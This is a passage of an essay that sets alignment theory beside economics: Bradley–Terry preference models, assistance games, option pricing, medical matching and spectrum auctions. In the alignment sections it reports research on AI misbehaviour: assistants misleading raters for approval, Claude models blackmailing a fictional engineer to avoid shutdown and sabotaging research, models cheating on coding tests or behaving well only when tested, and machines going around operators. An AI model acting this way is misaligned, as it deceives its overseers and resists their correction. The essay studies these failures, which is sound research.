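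This result later led to direct preference optimization, a training method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that developers adopted widely. Solving the equation for the score r gives r = β log(p/p₀) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a question. The constant cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

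But the formula describes people, and training a machine with it does not make people fit it. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred in any comparison.

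The raters may also prefer the wrong answer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that an assistant rewarded for approval can gain by misleading the rater. In this case, the mathematics has reached the system along with a false assumption about people.

### Assistance games

Assistance games take up the earlier idea of a machine that is unsure what its user values. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal, θ. At each step t, the environment is in some state s, the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant an action aᴿ. Together they try to maximize

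J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

R is the reward for one step, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, the sum runs over all steps, and E is the average over possible goals and chance events. The assistant's reward depends on the true goal, not the person's approval, so in the model it gains nothing by appearing helpful when it is not. It can also gain by asking a question or watching the person, because better information about θ leads to better actions.

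Finding the best strategies is generally intractable, because the assistant has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Earlier researchers mostly studied games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game in a version of Minecraft where the assistant helps a person build a house out of blocks without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each correct action with a block adds 1 point to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

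A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early attempts to build were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and used a search like those in chess and Go programs to choose the assistant's actions. When they paired this assistant with a simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and saved only 4 actions.

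The results also held with real people, who rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. When the assistant had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, the assistant often removed the other extra blocks. This trained system learned from correction as the theory predicts.

To try to make the standard method work, the researchers also rewarded an assistant only for the blocks it placed correctly itself. They noted that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might get more reward by keeping the person from building. A small change that makes training easier can therefore remove the property the theory was supposed to provide.

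The method also needs a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated people who build as efficiently as they can, which is how economists often model behavior. These finished 99% to 100% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people, and predicted people's individual actions badly. A model that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning produced the best assistants. The assistant came from a theory of rational cooperation, but it worked well because its model of the person used data on how real people build.

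Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a different way for a wrong model of people to cause trouble in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks already stand in a tower. The next block has to go beside the tower for shape 1, but can go beside it or on top for shape 2. The person wants shape 1, but the robot initially gives shape 1 a probability of only 30%.

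The person puts a block beside the tower. The robot assumes that people ignore its presence, so it expects someone who wants shape 2 to make this move half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of shape 1 rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. This is still below half, so the robot builds shape 2. A block on top would have been evidence for shape 2. The person therefore has no move that would correct the robot, even though the robot is uncertain about the goal and reasons perfectly from its assumptions.

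The remedy is a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. It reasons that someone who wanted shape 2 would put the block on top, where the robot could not misread it, so it infers shape 1 from a block beside the tower. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in a special class of games this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives an optimal solution without the usual long calculation. They confirmed this in a simple block-building example. But a person who wants shape 2 and puts a block beside the tower without thinking about the robot will mislead it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the worry that such robots depend more on how people behave, and reply that the robots also give people more control over the outcome.

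Neither experiment involved a language model. As future work, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could treat a conversation as an assistance game, with one language model simulating the user and another judging whether the user's task was done.

### Machines built to fit the rational agent

People do not choose like the rational agent of economics, but perhaps machines could. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim of AI research as building "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. If researchers build such machines, the economic model will describe them accurately, and theorems about rational agents will apply to them.

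Naudé (2023), however, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that AI systems, like people, can be only boundedly rational because they have finite time and memory. Naudé also thinks expected utility theory suits only "small worlds", where someone can list the possible outcomes in advance. General-purpose language models have since moved far beyond such settings, but their developers did not achieve this by writing down a utility function for the models to maximize.

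In one respect a language model fits an economic theory exactly, because engineers built the theory's choice rule into it. When the model has to answer with a single token, such as the letter of an option, it computes a number v for each option and chooses option i with probability e^v(i) divided by the sum of e^v over all the options. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out, this is the conditional logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed for human choices, though economists can only hope that people choose this way. For two options, the rule has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula.

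The rule does not guarantee sensible values of v. They could change when someone swaps the letters that label two options, even though the swap does not change what the options are worth. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* distinguishes coherence about the economic content of a choice from indifference to features that should not matter, and reports a clear difference between the two. So even if the rule is exactly right, the machine may not be rational.

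Economists test consistency by looking for choices that no set of stable preferences could explain. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on each of two trips. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, the shopper buys 5 loaves. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys 5 apples. Each time, the other basket would have cost $5, so the choices contradict each other. One common index measures how far all the budgets would have to shrink before such contradictions disappeared. A consistent shopper scores 1, and this one scores 0.5.

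*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews experiments of this type on language models. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average score was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people scored in similar experiments. But with only two goods and few budgets, a chooser has fewer chances to contradict itself. In a 2025 study, telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise finds that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also questions how well the tests apply to language models, since economists designed them for a single person choosing within a budget.

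Other evidence suggests that developers are moving models away from human habits of choice. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models with people in a large collection of psychology experiments. Models trained only to predict text matched human behavior better from one generation to the next. The later training that turns them into assistants made the match worse, and the effect was larger in newer models. One explanation in the paper is that training on reasoning tasks replaces human shortcuts and biases with correct answers. Such training may make a model more rational even if no one designed it to fit economic theory.

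Parkes and Wellman's point therefore holds for some parts of current models and some kinds of choice. Even perfect consistency would be a limited success, because a model can consistently pursue something terrible. A model can also have consistent preferences but make little effort to satisfy them. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models had stable preferences between outcomes but did not write better essays to get the outcomes they preferred.

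### Writing about AI as training data

Theories can also change what they describe by changing the people who learn them, as when traders who used an option-pricing formula moved market prices toward the prices it predicted. The influence may be more direct with language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, including science fiction about murderous computers and alignment researchers' predictions that AI systems will deceive people. A model might learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

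Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary internet text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either badly or well.

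The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. They had written the artificial documents to match about two thirds of these questions. The rest came from textbook material that the documents did not cover. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Questions matched by the documents | Other questions |
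|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI made the models choose worse. Adding more stories of misbehavior did little further harm, and none on the questions that the documents did not match. Even the worst result was about 50%, the score a model would get by picking at random. Stories of good behavior had a far larger effect, which extended to the unmatched questions.

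The researchers then gave all four models the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The harm from those documents lasted only when the researchers added them at a different point in training. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and that the cost of training kept them from repeating the runs.

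In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They used midtraining, an extra stage between training on general text and training to act as an assistant. They trained one copy on roughly 340 million tokens about aligned AI and another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and skipped the stage for a third. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

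On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than the smaller models did. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on text about AI usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. When the copies acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehavior may make it easier for a model to learn later what to avoid. The company tested only one kind of document, and more text might have had a larger effect.

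These experiments give theorists little reason to stop writing about how AI could go wrong. The harm occurs in small models that choose between two written options, but nobody has shown that it persists in a capable model working on realistic tasks.

Anthropic's researchers are more inclined to blame the training text. In 2025 they reported that models from several companies, including their own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behavior largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover tool use. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AI. In a related test, Claude sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a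 different name.

The researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The result supports their explanation but does not prove it, since good stories could help even if bad ones had never caused the problem. In further experiments, the improvement survived reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effects OpenAI measured. But Kutasov and colleagues used different documents from OpenAI's, and their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's covered only abilities such as mathematics and coding.

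### A specification that a model reads

Constitution documents combine the influence of a model's builders with the influence of text. Developers can train a language model on text that explains a specification, although they cannot program the specification into it line by line. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical later training can learn different values from the same examples, depending on which specification their earlier training text explained.

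Explanations seem to matter as well as rules. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down a chance to misbehave, and its rate of misbehavior in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations where the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well.

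Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how robust a specification learned in this way is. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter requires the clerk to choose by qualifications and fairness, without regard to price. They trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about this charter and then on 8,192 sample decisions. In every sample, the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the samples did not show whether the clerk was following the charter or choosing by price.

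When the two reasons later pointed to different crews, a version of the model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training, except that in 164 of the samples (2%) the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

They also tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never seen in the sample decisions. The samples clearly followed five of the charter's seven clauses and left out the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed the missing clauses 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those clauses without examples of anyone following them. The method was therefore weakest in situations for which developers have no examples, which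 is where a specification is most valuable.

The charter world is simple, the researchers ran most conditions only once, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used here. Still, the failure would have been easy to miss. After the 164 conflicting samples, the model's knowledge of the charter was as good as before, and it stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often. Baines and colleagues could see the difference only in which crews it chose.

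## Economics that changes and designs markets

Traders have changed prices by using economic theories, and since the 1990s economists have written rules for hiring doctors, selling radio spectrum and trading electricity. These branches of economics did better than general equilibrium theory, but partly for reasons other than their power to shape markets.

### Option pricing

A call option is the right to buy a share on a future date at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 in a year. An option to buy it for $100 will pay either $20 or nothing. A trader who sells three options and buys two shares will have 2 × 120 − 3 × 20 = $180 if the share rises, and 2 × 90 = $180 if it falls. If interest rates are zero, a certain $180 in a year is worth $180 now. The two shares cost $200, so the three options should bring in $20, or $6.67 each. This price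 doesn't depend on the probability that the share will rise. If buyers are paying $8, the trader makes $4 without any risk, and traders who keep doing this push the price down.

In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that extends this reasoning to shares whose prices move continuously:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the value of the option, S the share price, K the strike price, T the number of years left and r the interest rate on safe loans. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share price fluctuates in a year. For a one-year option to buy a $100 share for $100, with a volatility of 20% and no interest, the formula gives $7.97. N(d₁) is then 0.54, so a trader should hold 0.54 of a share for each option sold and adjust this as the share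 price moves.

The formula assumes that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow at the safe rate to buy shares, and that nobody pays a penalty for selling borrowed ones. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, calls these assumptions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Commissions were high, US regulations limited borrowing to buy shares, and share lenders kept the proceeds when borrowers sold the shares. When Black and Scholes checked the formula against a New York broker's records, it fitted only roughly. It did even worse at first on the options exchange that opened in Chicago in 1973. But by the second half of the 1970s, the differences between the formula's prices and Chicago's had become too small to matter economically.

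*Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the Black-Scholes formula succeeded because traders used it to decide what to buy and sell, and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, rather than because it described price patterns that already existed. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options that were overpriced relative to others on the same share. They sold those and bought the cheaper ones, which moved both prices toward the formula. Regulators also let professional options traders borrow the full cost of the shares they held as protection, as long as they held about as many as the model recommended, which made one of the model's own assumptions true.

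Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that it may be too easy to say that a theory shapes a market. People's actions make up a market, so in a weak sense their ideas always shape it. An extreme version of the claim is that traders would have made any formula come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. MacKenzie rejects that version as crude, and the example above shows why. Traders who believed a formula that valued the option at $8 would have lost money to anyone who worked out the $6.67 value.

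Prices might also have moved toward the formula without Black and Scholes. By 1967 the mathematician Edward Thorp was already using almost the same formula, which he had reached partly by guesswork, to find overpriced options to sell. MacKenzie also says the formula's assumptions became more realistic partly because of new technology, which cut trading costs, and the political campaign for free markets. The theory probably sped up changes that had other causes too.

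The formula's success only partly lasted. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6% and futures on the S&P 500, another index, fell by 29% (MacKenzie 2006, *An engine, not a camera*). If volatility is 20% a year, the standard deviation of a day's movement is about 1.3%, so a fall of 22.6% is practically impossible under the formula's assumptions. Since the crash, options that pay out when share indexes fall sharply have cost more than the formula implies. The formula allows only one volatility per share or index, whatever the strike price. Suppose traders use 20% for an option to sell a $100 share at $100, but 30% for an option to sell it at $80. The second option then costs $3.53, while the formula with a single volatility of 20% gives $1.19.

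Before the crash, some large investors used portfolio insurance, which was based on option theory and required them to sell as prices fell. MacKenzie thinks these sales may have made the crash worse. If so, using the theory helped make its assumptions false.

Traders could change commissions, borrowing rules and option prices, but they could not make share prices move as smoothly as the mathematics required. Ten years of good predictions in ordinary markets also did not show what would happen in a crash. Similarly, an AI model trained on text that describes a theory might behave as the theory recommends in everyday use but depart from it in the rare situations where the stakes are highest.

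### Matching doctors with hospitals

Unlike Black and Scholes, who did not set out to redesign the options market, Alvin Roth deliberately set out to redesign the market in which new American doctors find their first hospital jobs. He described the work in *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002).

By the 1940s hospitals were competing so hard for medical students that they appointed them two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the students' abilities or interests. In 1945 medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and references until a set date. This stopped the early hiring, but students who had one offer and were on the waiting list for a better one put off their decisions as long as they could. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse. After interviews, students and hospitals sent it ranked lists of each other, and it matched them by a fixed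 procedure. Until the 1970s the clearinghouse filled over 95% of the positions.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the mathematics of such procedures in 1962. Roth later showed that the clearinghouse had been using an equivalent of their method, deferred acceptance, since 1951. Doctors had arrived at it after trying and dropping another procedure, so in this market the working design came before the theory.

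Suppose three students and three hospitals, each with one position, submit these lists:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | City | Lake | Hill |
| Cara | Lake | Hill | City |
| City | Cara | Ana | Ben |
| Lake | Ben | Cara | Ana |
| Hill | Ana | Cara | Ben |

In the version where students apply, Ana and Ben apply first to City, and Cara to Lake. City prefers Ana, so it holds her application and rejects Ben's. Lake holds Cara's. Ben then applies to Lake, which prefers him and drops Cara. She applies to Hill, which has no other applicant. No one applies anywhere else, so the matches become final, with Ana at City, Ben at Lake and Cara at Hill. The procedure is called deferred acceptance because hospitals only hold applications, as Lake did with Cara's, and accept none until the end.

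This matching is stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. Ben would prefer City, but City prefers Ana to him. Cara would prefer Lake, but Lake prefers Ben to her. In general, if a student prefers some hospital to the one she ends up with, she must already have applied there, and it turned her down either because it had filled its positions with people it preferred or because it did not want her at all.

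If hospitals make the offers instead, each offers its position to its first choice. City makes an offer to Cara, Lake to Ben and Hill to Ana. Everyone has exactly one offer, so the procedure ends at once. This matching is also stable, but Ana and Cara now have their last choices.

Roth lists four results for the simple model, in which hospitals may have several positions but rank students individually:

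- At least one stable matching always exists.
- When students apply, each gets the best position they could have in any stable matching, and each hospital does as badly as it can in one. The reverse holds when hospitals make the offers.
- Every stable matching fills the same positions and leaves the same students without one.
- When students apply, no student can gain by submitting a false list. No stable procedure can guarantee this for students and hospitals at once.

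If hospitals made the offers, Cara could gain by submitting a false list. If she left City off her list, City would make an offer to Ana, who would drop Hill to accept it, and Hill would then make an offer to Cara. Cara would get Hill, her second choice, instead of City, her third.

### Whether stability matters

Theorists can define many attractive properties for a clearinghouse, but a proof does not show which of them keep a real one in use. Roth looked for evidence in Britain, where regions had tried different procedures for matching new doctors to jobs. The stable procedures in Edinburgh and Cardiff both lasted, while four of six unstable ones failed.

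One of the clearinghouses that failed was in Newcastle. It multiplied the rank a student gave a hospital by the rank the hospital gave the student, and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A student and a hospital that ranked each other fourth had a product of 16, so the hospital could instead be matched with its fifteenth choice if that student had ranked it first, for a product of 15. The hospital and its fourth choice could then both have a reason to arrange a match outside the clearinghouse.

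The British regions differed in other ways, so John Kagel and Roth compared the Edinburgh and Newcastle procedures in a laboratory. In each market, six participants played hospitals and six played doctors, and each earned $4 to $16 for a match. They could match in any of three periods, but each paid $2 to match in the first or $1 to match in the second. After ten markets without a clearinghouse, participants were still matching early, at a total cost of around $8 per market. Kagel and Roth then ran fifteen more markets in which one of the two procedures matched anyone still available in the last period. At first the two procedures did about equally well. By the last five markets, participants with the stable Edinburgh procedure were matching early less often, while those with the Newcastle procedure were matching early as often as before.

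The groups were small and the stakes were a few dollars, but the groups differed only in the procedure they used. The experiment therefore makes it more likely that the procedure also explains what happened in Britain. A follow-up by Utku Ünver helped explain why two unstable procedures survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital. They did no better than Newcastle's in the laboratory, but each served the graduates of a single medical school applying to its associated hospitals, which may have protected them.

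### Why couples break the theorems

In the simple model, every applicant wants one job and judges it on its own. In the 1970s a growing number of students married each other and wanted two jobs in the same city. The clearinghouse first asked each couple to name a leading member, matched that person in the usual way and then looked for a nearby job for the other. One partner might get an excellent job in Boston and the other a poor one, even though hospitals in New York would have taken both. As Roth puts it, "you can't be happier than your spouse", so many couples made their own arrangements with hospitals.

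The clearinghouse later let couples rank pairs of jobs, which brought them back. But when couples rank pairs, a stable matching may not exist. Suppose City and Lake have one position each. Dan and Eva are a couple who will accept only City for Dan and Lake for Eva. Finn is single and prefers City to Lake. City prefers Dan to Finn, and Lake prefers Finn to Eva.

If Dan works at City and Eva at Lake, Lake and Finn, who is unemployed, would both gain if Finn replaced Eva. Once he does, Dan leaves City, because he will not work there unless Eva is at Lake. Finn then moves to City. Lake is now willing to take Eva, and City prefers Dan to Finn, so the couple returns and the cycle starts again. Under every possible matching, somebody has a reason to change it.

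Besides couples, the match had to handle applicants who needed a first-year job and a second-year job that fitted together, and hospitals that wanted an even number of doctors. With these complications, none of the guarantees in the list above holds. Roth had published a counterexample with couples in 1984 but had taken the problem no further. In 1995, amid complaints that the match favored hospitals, the clearinghouse hired him to design a new procedure, which had to work even though no theorem guaranteed that it could.

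Roth and Elliott Peranson built a procedure that starts with applications from students and repairs instabilities one at a time. When a couple withdraws from a hospital that would now accept a student it had rejected, the procedure lets that student apply there again. The order of these steps made no difference in most tests on earlier years' lists, and affected about one match in 10,000 overall. They chose to process single students before couples because that was fastest.

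The counterexamples hardly mattered in real data. Roth and Peranson used preference lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Each year had more than 20,000 applicants, of whom between 694 and 1,008 belonged to couples. The program found a stable matching every time. Over the five years, having students apply to hospitals instead of having hospitals make offers would have changed the jobs of 91 people out of about 111,000. Of these, 65 would have preferred the student version, whereas the simple model predicts that all 91 would. Only two people would have had a job under one version and none under the other.

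These figures might be misleading, because if students had learned to submit false lists skillfully, there could seem to be few stable matchings even when there were many. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated simple markets where they knew everyone's true preferences. When 500 applicants with unrelated tastes ranked all 500 employers, over 90% of them got different jobs in different stable matchings. When applicants ranked only a few employers, the share fell quickly as the market grew. Real applicants rank only places that interviewed them, usually fewer than 15, so the simulations reproduced what the designers had seen in the lists.

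The clearinghouse adopted the design in 1997 and first used it in 1998. The political argument had also ended, because the data showed that hardly anyone's job depended on which side the procedure favored. Many people had expected the results to cause bitter disagreement.

Roth wrote in 2002 that there might be theorems explaining why large markets behave so well. In 2013 Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth proved such a theorem. Under certain conditions, including short lists and relatively few couples, a stable matching becomes almost certain to exist as the market grows. By then the clearinghouse had been running on the new procedure for fifteen years. Its designers had still drawn on the old theorems for the idea of stability, a starting procedure and an understanding of what could go wrong. Roth compares this to building a suspension bridge, where engineers start from a simple model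 with perfectly rigid beams and then account for wind, water and soil.

### New Zealand's second-price auctions

Market designers can also apply a correct theorem and get a poor result. When New Zealand began to sell rights to radio frequencies in 1990, the government followed a consulting firm's advice and used sealed bids with a second-price rule, which the economist William Vickrey had analyzed in 1961. Under this rule, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

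In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, which makes bidding simple. Suppose a license is worth $100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $80, a bid of $100 wins and the bidder pays $80. Lowering the bid to $90 would not reduce the price, but it would lose the license if the rival had bid $95. Raising it to $120 would make a difference only if the rival had bid between $100 and $120, and then the winner would pay more than the license was worth. Bidding the true value is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

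The results embarrassed the government. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, quotes two cases from an article by John McMillan. In one, a firm that bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. In the other, the highest bid was NZ$7 million and the second was NZ$5,000. Consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the sales brought in NZ$36 million. Competition for some rights was very weak. For one of them, the New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Bids and Regulations* (1990) lists a top bid of $500,000, then bids of $101,000 and $1,122, and three bids of zero at the bottom. If the second bidder had stayed away, the winner would have paid $1,122 under the second-price rule.

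The gap between bids and payments overstates the revenue New Zealand lost, because winners would have bid less if they had had to pay their own bids. New Zealand soon switched to making winners pay what they bid. Milgrom points out that this change did not guarantee higher prices but did hide the winners' profits from the public. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that prices for New Zealand's cellular licenses were close to those in later US auctions after adjusting for demographic differences. A minimum price would have prevented the most embarrassing results.

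Milgrom thinks the more serious mistake was to sell nearly identical licenses in separate auctions at the same time. The second-price result assumes a bidder can value each license without knowing which others it will win. A firm that wants only one of seven television licenses cannot do this. If it bids its full value on all seven, it may win several it does not need. If it bids on one, it may pick the one everyone else wants.

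The bids for seven such licenses show the confusion. The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 on each of six licenses and won one, for NZ$100,000. It did not bid on the seventh, where the winner bid only NZ$255,124, so another bid of NZ$401,000 would have won that one too. Sky Network TV won four and paid NZ$401,000 for each. The theorem was true but applied to a different kind of sale, and being able to choose the rules does not help designers who start from the wrong model. The government could have used a rule that suited identical licenses, such as giving them to the seven highest bidders at a price equal to the eighth-highest bid.

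### The US spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced a larger version of the same problem. In 1993 Congress authorized it to auction spectrum and told it to begin by July 1994. Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist in charge, drafted a proposal so complicated that telecommunications companies hired economists to advise them on it. The FCC eventually adopted a design based on proposals by Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee.

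In a simultaneous ascending auction, bidding on every license stays open until nobody makes a new bid on any of them. After each round, bidders see the highest bid for each license. If two similar licenses stand at $50 million and $40 million, a company outbid on the first can switch to the second, so their prices tend to converge. An activity rule stops bidders from waiting to see what others do. For example, a company that has been bidding on ten licenses cannot start bidding on eleven late in the auction.

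The first auction, of licenses for nationwide paging and messaging, went much as the designers had hoped. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* reports that five similar licenses sold for exactly $80 million each, and three smaller ones for between $47.0 million and $47.5 million. By contrast, when RCA sold seven similar satellite transponders one after another in 1981, prices went from $14.4 million down to $10.7 million. The similar prices in the license auction suggest that bidders had less guessing to do, but they do not prove that licenses went to the companies that could make the best use of them.

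The theory was weaker when licenses were complements, so that owning one made another more valuable. McAfee gives an example with three identical licenses and two bidders. To each bidder, one license is worth 1, two are worth 4, and a third adds nothing. At any price below 2, each bidder wants at least two licenses, so together they want more than three. At any price above 2, neither wants any. At exactly 2, each wants either two or none. No single price makes them want exactly three in total, and a bidder who stops with one license may have paid nearly 2 for something worth 1. Complements cause the same kind of problem as couples in the medical match, because the value of one thing depends on getting another.

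Economists and philosophers disagree about how much credit theory deserves for these auctions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), which awarded Milgrom and Wilson the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that insights from their work "directly shaped the design of important real-world markets". Francesco Guala, a philosopher who studied the auctions in 2001, emphasized the laboratory tests that Charles Plott and colleagues ran at the California Institute of Technology. The rules affected each other in ways the theory did not predict, so people had to test them together. In 2006 the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argued that no model matched the actual auction, and that economists had used theory as a source of suggestions that experiments had to confirm.

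The historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah is more critical. He argued in 2008 that companies had hired the economists to promote rules that suited the companies, and that the auctions failed some of the government's own aims. Congress wanted small businesses to take part, but in a 1996 auction reserved for smaller firms, several of the biggest winners could not pay what they had bid. Defenders can blame the government's decision to let winners pay in installments, rather than the bidding rules. But a designer who takes credit for a market's success has to consider all of its rules. When the Australian government sold satellite television licenses, it did not ask for deposits, so bidders could withdraw high bids at no cost. Withdrawals lowered the price of one license from A$212 million to A$117 million.

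Milgrom (2024) concedes much of what Guala and Alexandrova say. Milgrom recalls that the FCC auction took only months to design, and that almost all earlier theory concerned single items or substitutes, which are items that can replace each other. Milgrom studied the design's properties after the auction had inspired the work, and wrote that real markets require more than proving theorems about models. Theory did help the designers anticipate problems by explaining why separate sealed bids leave bidders guessing and why complements cause difficulties, but no theorem guaranteed that the whole set of rules would work.

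### Which of these checks alignment theory has

Market designers had to deliver something that worked, and other people could see whether it did. Hospitals and students could leave a bad clearinghouse, and newspapers could report that a license had sold for NZ$6. This pressure did not come from the mathematics, since general equilibrium theorists used many of the same tools and nobody was waiting to use their existence proofs the following year.

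Some alignment theory is now being tested in a similar way. Researchers have trained agents to be neutral about shutdown and assistants to play assistance games, and both showed drawbacks and weaknesses that the theorems had not covered. Agent foundations has not yet produced a system to test, so a bad assumption in it can last longer.

Roth also had five years of real preference lists, which showed how often the known counterexamples came up. Alignment researchers can do something similar with present AI models by measuring how often a failure that theory allows occurs in practice. Their results will be a less reliable guide to the future, because a new AI system may be far more capable than the one before it, while medical students change little from one year to the next.

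Experiments are in some ways easier with AI models than with people. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition, while Kagel and Roth had twelve people in each market. But the participants in their experiment had no reason to mislead the researchers about how they would behave outside the laboratory. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only during tests, and then more runs would give a more precise but still wrong estimate of how it behaves the rest of the time.

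Compared with market designers, alignment theorists are at the greatest disadvantage in learning from repeated trials. The medical match runs every year, and a bad one would have harmed many careers without preventing the next attempt. New Zealand lost some money on its spectrum auctions and changed the rules. The FCC kept revising its own auctions after 1994. AI developers can also learn from failures that people notice and survive, but alignment theorists worry most about failures that leave no second attempt.

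Market designers also changed only the rules under which people acted, not their preferences. Alignment theorists can design such rules too, for example for one AI system that checks another's work. The rule that protects students who submit honest lists is attractive here because it works whatever the other students want or do, and robust contract theory looks for rules with similar strengths. But such rules help only if the participants stay within them. A stable matching keeps doctors in the clearinghouse because no student and hospital can both gain by going around it. The machine in the off-switch calculation does gain by going around its operators, and the case of medical couples shows that rules can remove this incentive for most participants but leave it for others.

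## Capability and safety as aims of a formal programme

Designers of matching markets could learn which procedures worked because hospitals and students left clearinghouses that matched them badly. Logicist AI had a similar check, since anyone could see whether a machine could reason about everyday life. Safety is harder to check, because an unsafe machine can look safe for a long time. Defenders of alignment theory reply that aiming at safety makes the theorist's job smaller, because a theorist may be able to prove one property of a machine without knowing how to build it.

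### The frame and qualification problems

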